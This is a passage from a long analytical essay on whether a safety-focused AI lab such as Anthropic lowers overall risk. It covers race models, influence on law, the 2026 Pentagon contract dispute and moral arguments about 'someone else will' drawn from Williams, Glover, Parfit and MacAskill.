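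A lab's influence can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But the same revision commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards where it can do so at a similar cost, so another company could also raise Anthropic's standards.

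Dubach suggests judging the race to the top by whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities, and thought in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. OpenAI took 13 weeks to follow Anthropic's framework, and Meta took over 16 months, while a record-setting model typically leads for about seven weeks. The comparison is rough because a company can overtake a rival's model without copying it, but it gives little support to the idea that safety practices spread faster.

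### Influence on law

A law can bind companies that would not voluntarily copy a competitor's safety practices. Anthropic says that the principles in frameworks like its own helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. SB 53 and the European code closely resemble those frameworks. SB 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European code asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do.

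The code covers at least one company that the voluntary system did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Mistral among the code's signatories.

Without Anthropic, METR and others would still have proposed thresholds, and lawmakers would still have wanted something to regulate, but they might not have had the example of a large company already following such rules. Anthropic reports that it met its stricter standard for dangerous models at a reasonable cost, which makes it harder for another developer to tell a legislature that compliance is impossible. This seems to be the best reason to think that a lab can influence law in ways that a research institute cannot.

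Such influence is easy to overrate, though. Dubach recalls that Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in June 2025, and that the Senate then voted against it 99 to 1. With a margin that wide, the ban would almost certainly have failed without his opposition.

Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that government action had been slow and that safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. Williams and Freund replied that if Anthropic believes the dangers require collective action, then by its own logic it should push harder for regulation than it had.

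In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Amodei says these steps are similar to Anthropic's, but Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

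### Being first with a safer system

Amodei denies that the race to the top is about being first, but Anthropic argues that it would be worse if a less careful company were first. Williams and Freund summarise its reasoning as a fear that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone.

Suppose three labs are equally likely to be the first to build powerful AI, and whichever is first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 20%. Then a fourth lab enters that is as likely as the others to be first but would have only a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the other three don't change, the total risk falls to 17.5% (three quarters of 20% plus one quarter of 10%).

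But the new competitor may create race pressure, an incentive to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. If the other labs hurry and their risk rises to 24%, the total is 18% plus 2.5%, or 20.5%, which is higher than before the fourth lab arrived. So the new lab, though half as risky as its rivals, does harm on balance if it raises their risk by more than about one sixth, from 20% to 23.3%.

The rivals' risk can rise more before the gain disappears if the new lab is more likely to be first or is much safer than they are. The table assumes that the new lab's chance of being first comes equally from all the rivals, and that their risk starts at 20%.

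| New lab's own risk | 10% chance of being first | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 points | 5 points | 15 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 3.3 points | 10 points |
| 15% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points | 5 points |
| 18% | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 2 points |

If a lab is only slightly safer than the others, or unlikely to be first, even a small increase in the others' risk would outweigh the benefit of its taking part. Its example could also make the others safer. If it lowered the three rivals' risk from 20% to 18%, the total risk would fall to 16%, or to 18% if the lab had no chance of being first. When all four labs are equally likely to be first, a one-point change in all three rivals' risk changes the total three times as much as a one-point change in the lab's own. Anthropic's effect on OpenAI and Google therefore probably matters more than the safety of Claude.

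The new lab might also gain its chance of success mainly by reducing that of its most careful rival. Suppose the original three labs had risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the newcomer, also at 10%, drew its staff, money and customers entirely from the first. The overall risk would stay at 20%, because one careful lab would only have replaced another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their departure may have made OpenAI less cautious.

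All of this assumes that only the first powerful AI can cause a disaster. If any lab's system can cause one, a new lab adds risk even if it is safer than the others. Three labs that each have an independent 7% chance of causing a catastrophe produce a total risk of about 20%. Adding a fourth with half that chance raises the total to about 22%. To offset the risk it adds, the fourth lab would have to reduce each of the others' chances to about 5.9%. Amodei's partial reply is that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones.

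### What race models predict

Whether a fourth lab would push its rivals from 20% to 21% or to 24% depends on how competitors behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

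A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider n teams that don't know how capable anybody is, including themselves. If a team with safety level s lowers it by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. But its AI is now riskier by ε, which matters only when it wins, one time in n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

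s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this is above 1, the teams take every precaution. The number of teams affects only the loss, because cutting corners improves a team's chances by the same amount however many rivals it has. With more rivals, each team is less likely to be the one whose AI goes wrong, so it takes fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses these formulas with e set to 0.5. When µ is 1, a team can make up for a complete lack of capability by skimping on safety, but capability matters much more when µ is 5.

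| What the teams know | µ = 1, three teams | µ = 1, four teams | µ = 5, three teams | µ = 5, four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 63% | 68% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's capability | 53% | 61% | 14% | 18% |

Adding a fourth team usually makes disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. This doesn't describe AI in 2026 very well, because companies publish test scores and know roughly how they compare.

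The result depends on three assumptions, which help explain why Anthropic's defenders needn't accept it. It assumes that skimping on safety makes a team faster, that the first AI decides everything, and that all the teams are alike, so a fourth team would have the same enmity toward its rivals and the same willingness to cut corners. The model includes no careful entrant and no way for one team to improve another's standards.

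In the model, however, one careful team doesn't reduce the risk much. With four teams, µ at 1, e at 0.5 and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one team chose total safety and the others didn't change, it would win only about 1.6% of the time instead of 25%, because its caution would slow it down. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if caution slows it down little, its researchers are better than its rivals', or it can have influence without winning.

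In most recent models, adding competitors increases the danger. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, but each lab considers only the risk it adds itself, and finishing early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Two racing labs spend 11% of their computing power on making AI more capable and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three labs the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four or five they are 95% and 81%. The third lab adds 22 percentage points to the risk and the fourth only 6, because by then the labs are already putting as much computing power as they can into the race. If real companies behave like this, founding a lab does the most harm when few others exist.

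Gan chose the 75% and the 50% for the three-lab case and fitted the model to them, so only the changes around that point are results. The calculation also assumes that adding labs at the same speed leaves the total danger unchanged. If each lab's danger is held constant instead, each lab may slow down as more labs join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried. Gan also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. Anthropic's existence could therefore matter even if its chips and researchers would otherwise have gone to other companies.

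Gan also calculated that if one of three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The lab can do this without recruiting or persuading anyone, but a rule that bound all three would cut the risk to 6%. In this model, a lab that could raise the chance of such a rule by about 27 percentage points would reduce the risk as much by lobbying as by holding back.

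*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives some support to those who want a careful lab in the lead. It models two firms whose capabilities can exceed a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races, and only the leader ever pauses. The leader goes a certain distance past the threshold, then waits until safety or its rival catches up. When the danger is low enough, however, both firms may race forever.

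*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' unsafe choices depended more on how the race was going than on the size of the risk or their own appetite for risk. Falling behind drove those choices. A laboratory game is very different from a company with a board and a legal department, but the result casts some doubt on Amodei's belief that the race to the top works best when Anthropic leads, because a leader puts everyone else behind.

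Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan assumes that all the labs are alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* does too. It has only two players, who learn about safety at the same rate, though it sketches an extension in which they invest different amounts. These models are therefore good evidence that one more ordinary competitor would raise the risk, but much weaker evidence about a competitor that publishes its safety research, lobbies for regulation and sometimes holds back.

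### Better than its rivals but harmful on balance

People who have thought hard about Anthropic disagree about its overall effect, though many of its critics accept that it is more careful than its rivals. Matuschak quotes a critic at Lightcone, the group that runs LessWrong, who feared that Anthropic was only "adding another player to an AI arms race" unless its leaders were trustworthy.

Others defend the company by comparing it with what would probably have replaced it. One person who opposed the founding of both Anthropic and OpenAI now thinks founding Anthropic was a good decision, but has grown surer that founding OpenAI was a bad one. This person argues that if OpenAI took over Anthropic tomorrow, the other companies would keep the race going, and less trustworthy people would be in charge. A critic answered that ending the race means stopping every company in it, which is easier when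 there is one fewer. They disagree mainly about whether anybody could ever stop the race. If somebody could, the number of companies matters more than their character, which otherwise matters most.

Carlsmith's favourable verdict in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* deserves somewhat less weight because he published it about two weeks before starting work at the company, after showing it to its communications staff. But he also stated his doubts in it, and the critics have their own commitments.

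One forum commenter put numbers on the view that Anthropic is better than its rivals but still harmful, guessing that it does 75 units of harm for each dollar it spends while an average AI company does 100. If every dollar Anthropic spends replaces a dollar that a rival would have spent, it prevents 25 units of harm per dollar, but if every dollar is additional, it causes 75. On these figures, Anthropic reduces total harm only if more than three quarters of its activity would otherwise have taken place at other companies. The commenter also thought there was a smaller but significant chance that Anthropic is the most harmful company of all, because its reputation for safety could reassure people enough to prevent good regulation.

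## What one lab changes about who benefits and on what terms

A lab can change who benefits from advanced AI, and on what terms, even if it changes neither the risk of catastrophe nor when the technology arrives. Suppose two companies would each design the same malaria vaccine in the same month. One would license it to any factory that asked, and the other would sell it only to governments that bought its cloud services. Different people would get the vaccine, under different rules, depending on which company designed it.

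A lab's distribution effect can take four forms:

- It can change which countries lead in AI.
- It can refuse uses of its models that other developers would allow.
- It can change who gets access to the models, and when.
- It can change who receives the profits and who controls the company that earns them.

### One more democratic developer

According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that authoritarian governments could use AI to create surveillance states, and says it is committed to working with free societies to prevent this. The usual argument goes further, to the claim that whoever leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, so democracies must stay ahead and somebody in a democracy must build frontier models.

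This is a strong argument for having some developer in a democracy. But in 2026 the democracies have OpenAI, Google, xAI and others as well as Anthropic, and Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. If Anthropic disappeared while it had the best model, the next American company might need about seven weeks to match it. The American lead would then shrink from seven months to about five and a half. If OpenAI or Google had the best model at the time, the lead wouldn't shrink at all.

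Another developer is also insurance against any one company falling behind. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. He pointed out that it could have been one that failed to keep up.

The value of this insurance falls quickly as the number of democratic developers grows. Suppose the future is worth 100 years of benefits if democracies lead and 40 if an authoritarian state does, and each democratic developer has an independent 20% chance of falling behind the best authoritarian one. An authoritarian state then leads only if every democratic developer falls behind.

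| Democratic developers already at work | Chance that all fall behind | Chance with one more | Value of one more, in years of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.8% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.03% | 0.08 |

In this example, adding a second developer is worth almost ten years of benefits, and adding a fifth is worth about four weeks. Adding a fourth is still worth more than the three months of earlier arrival in the previous examples, so the argument still has some force when several developers exist.

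The table probably overstates the protection a new lab adds, though. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would set back every American company, so adding another would not help. A new lab also takes chips and researchers from the others. If a fourth lab's entry raised each of the other three's chance of falling behind from 20% to about 34%, it would add no protection.

The argument also depends on democracies using their lead well. Amodei doubted this enough in January 2026 to call for firm limits on how democratic governments use AI against their own people. Within weeks, his company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over two such limits.

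### The dispute with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems kill without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technological means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

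In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

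Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

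Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He cited a law that Congress had written to protect military systems from sabotage by an adversary, and the Pentagon's instructions had described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements.

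The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude after delivery, since it cannot alter or switch off a model the Pentagon already has.

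But the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

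Neither court could require the military to use Claude again. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor, so the lawsuits are about whether the government may punish a company for refusing. Whether the refusal kept AI out of the two prohibited uses depends on the companies that replaced Anthropic.

### Who took on the work, and on what terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms and quotes parts of the contract.

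| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that its policy for the military allows | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data (added on 2 March) |
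| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, access only through the cloud, OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI accepted the general clause that Anthropic had refused. The limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract is also weaker, because it applies only where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI answers that fully autonomous weapons need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract doesn't allow, and that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. OpenAI's agreement looks stronger than Anthropic's on enforcement, because OpenAI can run filters on what the military does with its models, while Anthropic had to trust its customer.

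Amodei disagreed. In a leaked message to staff, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost the contract to OpenAI, which had an equally obvious interest in describing its deal as the safer one.

Much less is public about the other suppliers. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), to put their technology on its classified networks. Google's deal reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" (Hiru News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*). *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticizes the Pentagon for releasing no meaningful information about safeguards in these contracts. OpenAI said it had asked the government to offer all labs the same terms, but outsiders can't tell whether the other labs got them or wanted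 them.

Replacing Claude took about seven months. In September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that work on Maven, a military data-analysis system, had moved months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The military kept Claude during the changeover, so it was probably never without a frontier model.

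Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the negotiations against Anthropic, so he was unlikely to say the replacements were worse. But even if he exaggerated, substitution was nearly complete within the year.

### What the refusal changed

If the Pentagon wanted AI for either of the two prohibited uses, Anthropic's refusal probably did little to prevent it. Any remaining protection comes mainly from the law and from the conditions that other suppliers negotiated. There may also have been little to prevent, since OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and wasn't planning it. If so, Anthropic lost the contract over a use that would not have happened under anyone's terms, though a written limit could still matter if a later government had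 different plans.

A lab's public refusal can sometimes get a competitor a better contract than the lab could get for itself, and Anthropic's may have done so for OpenAI. OpenAI's original contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Three days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a much more explicit ban on domestic surveillance, including the use of personal data bought from companies. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles clear and doesn't credit Anthropic. But its announcement answers Anthropic's published objections one by one, so the public argument at least gave it a reason to be specific.

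Its effect on the norm is harder to judge. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI and Google still signed, along with six other companies, within nine weeks of Hegseth's deadline. The Pentagon could easily do without one supplier that kept its prohibitions, but would have found it much harder to do without all of them. Here, having many developers in democracies protects the military if one company falls behind, but also makes each company's refusal less effective.

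Anthropic kept some bargaining power where rivals had no equivalent product. In April, while the litigation continued, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. This suggests that a lab's refusal matters most during the weeks or months when the lab is ahead. Anthropic's defenders can fairly cite this as a reason for a lab with scruples to stay at the frontier.

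If Lin's reasoning prevails, AI companies can criticise the government's use of their technology with less fear of punishment. But if the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon will have a precedent for treating a supplier's refusal as a security risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that former officials warned the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". If it stands, refusing might be more dangerous for other companies than if Anthropic had never refused.

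So far the comparison has been between Anthropic refusing and Anthropic giving in. Judging whether Anthropic should exist also means considering the years when it supplied the military. OpenAI says it had held back from classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thinks OpenAI was happy that Anthropic had taken on the burden. Without Anthropic, the Pentagon might therefore have put frontier models on its classified networks later, perhaps by a year or more, unless Google or another company had stepped in. People who want democracies to arm themselves quickly with AI will see the earlier adoption as a benefit of Anthropic's existence, while people who fear military AI will see it as a harm.

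### Customers, profits and the founders' shares

Most of Anthropic's customers would get much the same service from a rival at about the same time, so serving them has little effect on who benefits. But its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies excludes them on purpose. The effect depends on whether other American labs also refuse. An excluded company loses very little if one of them sells to it. If none does, it has to use a Chinese model some months behind the best, and its payments help a Chinese developer catch up. Some Chinese developers appear to obtain the American models' answers anyway and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

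Anthropic's support for export controls on chips may matter more, because the controls bind every American seller and no rival can step in. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. If Anthropic also stopped, the controls would lose one of their few supporters in the industry. However, they also have strong supporters in government, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's support has been decisive.

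When a customer pays Anthropic instead of Google, the money goes to different shareholders, but that alone doesn't help the public. But Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company itself has made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

Suppose the founders together own 10% of the company, so that their pledges would send 8% of its value to good causes. If a rival would otherwise have earned that money and its owners would have given away 2%, the lab's marginal effect is the other 6%. The effect would be smaller still if the founders would have made the same pledges had they stayed at OpenAI and grown rich there, because then their giving wouldn't depend on Anthropic's existence.

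The pledges also don't reduce the seven founders' power over Anthropic. According to Fortune, they can give their shares away without losing their votes. Donors usually choose which causes to support, so the founders would also gain a large say in what charities can afford to do. Someone who worries that AI will concentrate wealth therefore has some reason to prefer these founders to owners who would keep everything, but the pledges offer much less reassurance to someone who worries about a few people deciding how the world uses AI.

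## The moral weight of "if we don't, someone else will"

Suppose the evidence about risk, timing and distribution favors a safety-focused lab. Rivals would have built advanced AI anyway, and the lab's entry leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged or slightly lower. The lab then seems to do nothing wrong by taking part. Philosophers have argued about this excuse since the 1970s, mostly with examples about weapons, pollution and careers.

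The best-known example comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, published in 1973. A chemical weapons factory offers a job to George, a chemist who morally opposes such weapons. If George refuses, the factory will hire someone who will do the work with far greater zeal, so his refusal would lead to more weapons. Williams still thought George had a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the job would require him to work against one of his deepest commitments. Philosophers call this a reason of integrity.

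Williams thought the excuse sometimes had merit. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, describes Williams's companion example, in which Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have died anyway. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. He complained that utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, find the answer too easy and can't explain why Jim should feel torn.

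Like George, Anthropic fears what it works on and believes that less careful people would take its place. But George would fill an existing post, and the factory will employ one chemist in it, with the same budget and equipment, whether or not he accepts. His acceptance would also put no pressure on other weapons factories. A lab's founders, by contrast, create new posts, raise money, buy chips and give every other company one more rival to worry about.

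George also objects to the product itself. Amodei thinks well-made AI would cure diseases, so building it doesn't betray his commitments, and the integrity objection hardly applies to him. It applies much more strongly to someone who joins a lab while believing that nobody should be building superintelligence yet.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) noted that most people don't take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously. But anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, as Glover did, will find it hard to answer. He held that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he thought such cases were often misleading because acts have effects beyond the obvious one.

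Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of ethics course notes, explains Glover's main examples. One concerns what he called a size illusion. A donor who can't end a famine may conclude that giving makes no difference, even though the gift might save someone's life. A lab could make the same mistake about harm. With eight billion people alive, raising the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point amounts to eight million expected deaths, even though the increase looks trivial beside a total risk of 10%.

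In another example, a hundred villagers each have a hundred baked beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits each steal one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for taking a hundred beans, or one whole lunch.

He contrasted this with elections, which have a sharp threshold, because further votes change nothing once a candidate has a majority. AI development seems to involve both kinds of case. As with the stolen beans, small contributions to hurry add up, since each new competitor gives the others a little more reason to skimp on testing. Building the first superintelligence may be more like casting the winning vote, if it matters little afterwards who builds the next one. "Someone else will" is therefore a better excuse for crossing a threshold that others are about to cross than for adding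 to the hurry.

A common answer to this excuse is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover wasn't persuaded, because the answer depends on how you describe the act. If every company built frontier AI as fast as it could, the result might be a disaster, but if every company built it only with adequate precautions, the world might be fairly safe. Labs like to describe themselves as building AI more carefully than their rivals, which can't be true of all of them.

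### What several labs do together

Parfit (1984) first defends the ordinary counterfactual test in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped by rising floodwater, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. Four rescuers are enough, so if all five go to the platform, the ten die needlessly. This is true even though each of the five can claim a fifth of the rescue, or twenty lives. A company that joins four others already on course for the same cure is like the fifth rescuer.

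Parfit then shows where the test fails. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made him worse off, but it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In another of his cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that affects a thousand victims, increasing each victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. Together they inflict severe suffering, though no victim would notice if one torturer had not taken part.

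AI companies could be in a similar position. Suppose four of them each build because the other three will, and the result is a catastrophe that any one of them would have caused alone. Each can truthfully say that its choice didn't change the outcome. On Parfit's principle, this doesn't excuse any of them, because together they caused something none of them wanted. The lab may therefore still have done wrong even if its absence wouldn't have helped.

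Parfit's rule about who belongs to the guilty group gives Anthropic a good reply. The group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently. If it didn't have to be the smallest, he points out, it could include uninvolved people such as Fred Astaire. In one case, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. If X had behaved differently, Y would have had no reason to act and the man would have lived. X alone is guilty, and Y does what he ought to do.

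A lab is in Y's position if it builds only because others are racing, would stop if they did, and makes everyone safer by building. This can't be true of every company. If it were, none would be in X's position, and the companies would need only an agreement that lets them stop together.

In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups. He now thought it was enough to ask what each person's own act can be expected to achieve, allowing for the chance that others will act well too. He compared these situations to a landscape where higher ground means a better outcome. People in a flat valley neither gain nor lose by moving alone, and if enough of them move, they all reach the summit. People on a lower peak go downhill if they move alone, though they could all reach a higher summit together.

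People who disagree about whether Anthropic should stop by itself mostly disagree about which landscape it is in. The illustrative table below shows how a lab that believes it is more careful than its only rival would rate each outcome.

| | Rival builds | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lab builds | 60 | 70 |
| Lab stops | 50 | 100 |

If the rival is certain to build, the lab should build too, because building is worth 60 and stopping alone is worth 50, though both outcomes are worse than if both stopped. Stopping becomes the better bet once the chance that the rival will also stop exceeds 25%. But if the lab is no safer than its rival, every outcome in which anybody builds is worth 60. The lab then loses nothing by stopping alone, so it should stop if there is any chance that the rival will.

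The answer therefore depends heavily on the lab's opinion of itself. If every company thinks it is the careful one, each will put itself in the lab's place in the table, conclude that stopping alone would make things worse, and keep building.

Carlsmith considers a related objection in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. On some theories of rational choice, a person in a prisoner's dilemma should follow the policy she would like everyone who reasons similarly to follow, which might mean leaving the race. Carlsmith replies that some current and potential competitors apparently intend to charge ahead whatever anyone else does. Their decisions don't follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't expect them to stop because it has stopped. This is a good answer for those companies, but it doesn't cover companies that would stop if others did, and since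 September several of their leaders have said they would like to slow down together.

Parfit argued in 1984 that a person who makes the best choice, given what others do, may still not have done what he ought. If he could have persuaded the others to join him in something better, he should have done that. The same applies to a lab that builds advanced AI because others would build it anyway.

### Replaceable work

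MacAskill defends people who take well-paid but controversial jobs in order to give the money away. In his example, Sophie, a graduate, could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she didn't take the job, somebody else would, and she has no reason to produce more carbon dioxide than that person. Her taking the job therefore leaves nobody worse off, and her donations make the people who receive them better off. MacAskill argues that if the world's poorest people, whom climate change threatens, understood this, they would all ask her to take the job.

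Taking some jobs changes who suffers harm. A commodity trader who replaces another will make different trades, which hurt different people. MacAskill thinks such a job can still be the better choice if the harm is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater. He doubts, for example, that anyone should knowingly cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others. He refuses to defend some careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

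The argument about Sophie's job would support a lab that lowers the risk of catastrophe without doing other harm. Like carbon dioxide, the risk affects everybody, so the lab would make everybody a little safer, and everybody would have reason to ask it to go ahead. If Anthropic is right that it lowers the risk, this is a much better defence than the prospect of cures.

A lab that raises the risk needs to do much more good than harm. In the earlier worked example with tripled benefits, the lab came out ahead, but by far less than MacAskill has in mind, and many of the people it endangered would not be among those it cured.

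MacAskill cites the real-life example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used his earnings to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. People admire him, although he worked for a monstrous regime. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another owner would have, and George would help mainly by working without zeal. Amodei believes that Anthropic has the most influence over other companies when it leads, so it must do the dangerous work well, and Schindler seems a poor model for that.

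### Credit and choice

A lab may feel that it deserves some credit for a cure it discovered, even if a rival would have discovered the same one. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) proposes dividing credit by a method from cooperative game theory, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount that their arrival adds to the total value, taken over every order in which the participants could arrive one at a time.

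Suppose either of two labs alone would produce 100 units of benefit. Whichever lab arrives first adds 100, and the other adds nothing. Each lab's Shapley value is its average over the two possible orders, which is 50. Each lab's counterfactual contribution is 0, because the other would have produced everything. Shapley values likewise give Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time, half the credit each instead of none.

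| Situation | Counterfactual contribution of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two labs alone would produce 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Two labs produce 100 only if both take part | 100 | 50 |
| Ten people release the same harmful model, and the first release does all the damage (−10 million) | 0 | −1 million |

Shapley values always add up to the total. Counterfactual contributions add up to 0 in the first case and to 200 in the second, so no one can use them to divide a prize or a bill for damages. A court that relied on them might excuse all ten people who released the harmful model, since each could argue that the other nine would have caused the harm anyway. A lab that claims its Shapley share of the cures must also accept its share of the harm, just as it must assume the same world when it counts benefits and dangers.

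However, blame may not divide like this. In 1988 Parfit denied that there is a fixed amount of blame to share, and said that two murderers who shoot the same man don't each deserve only half of a single murderer's blame. If blame did divide, a reckless project would become more excusable with every company that joined it.

Credit for what people have already done can be a poor guide to what to do next. Suppose two labs are both certain to produce the 100 units, and a third group of founders could either start another lab or do something else worth 20. If they start the lab, each of the three has a Shapley value of about 33. That is more than 20, but the world gets 100 units when it could have had 120. The newcomers' credit comes entirely from the other two labs, whose values fall from 50 to 33. Parfit's fifth rescuer makes the same mistake when he counts twenty of the miners as saved by him.

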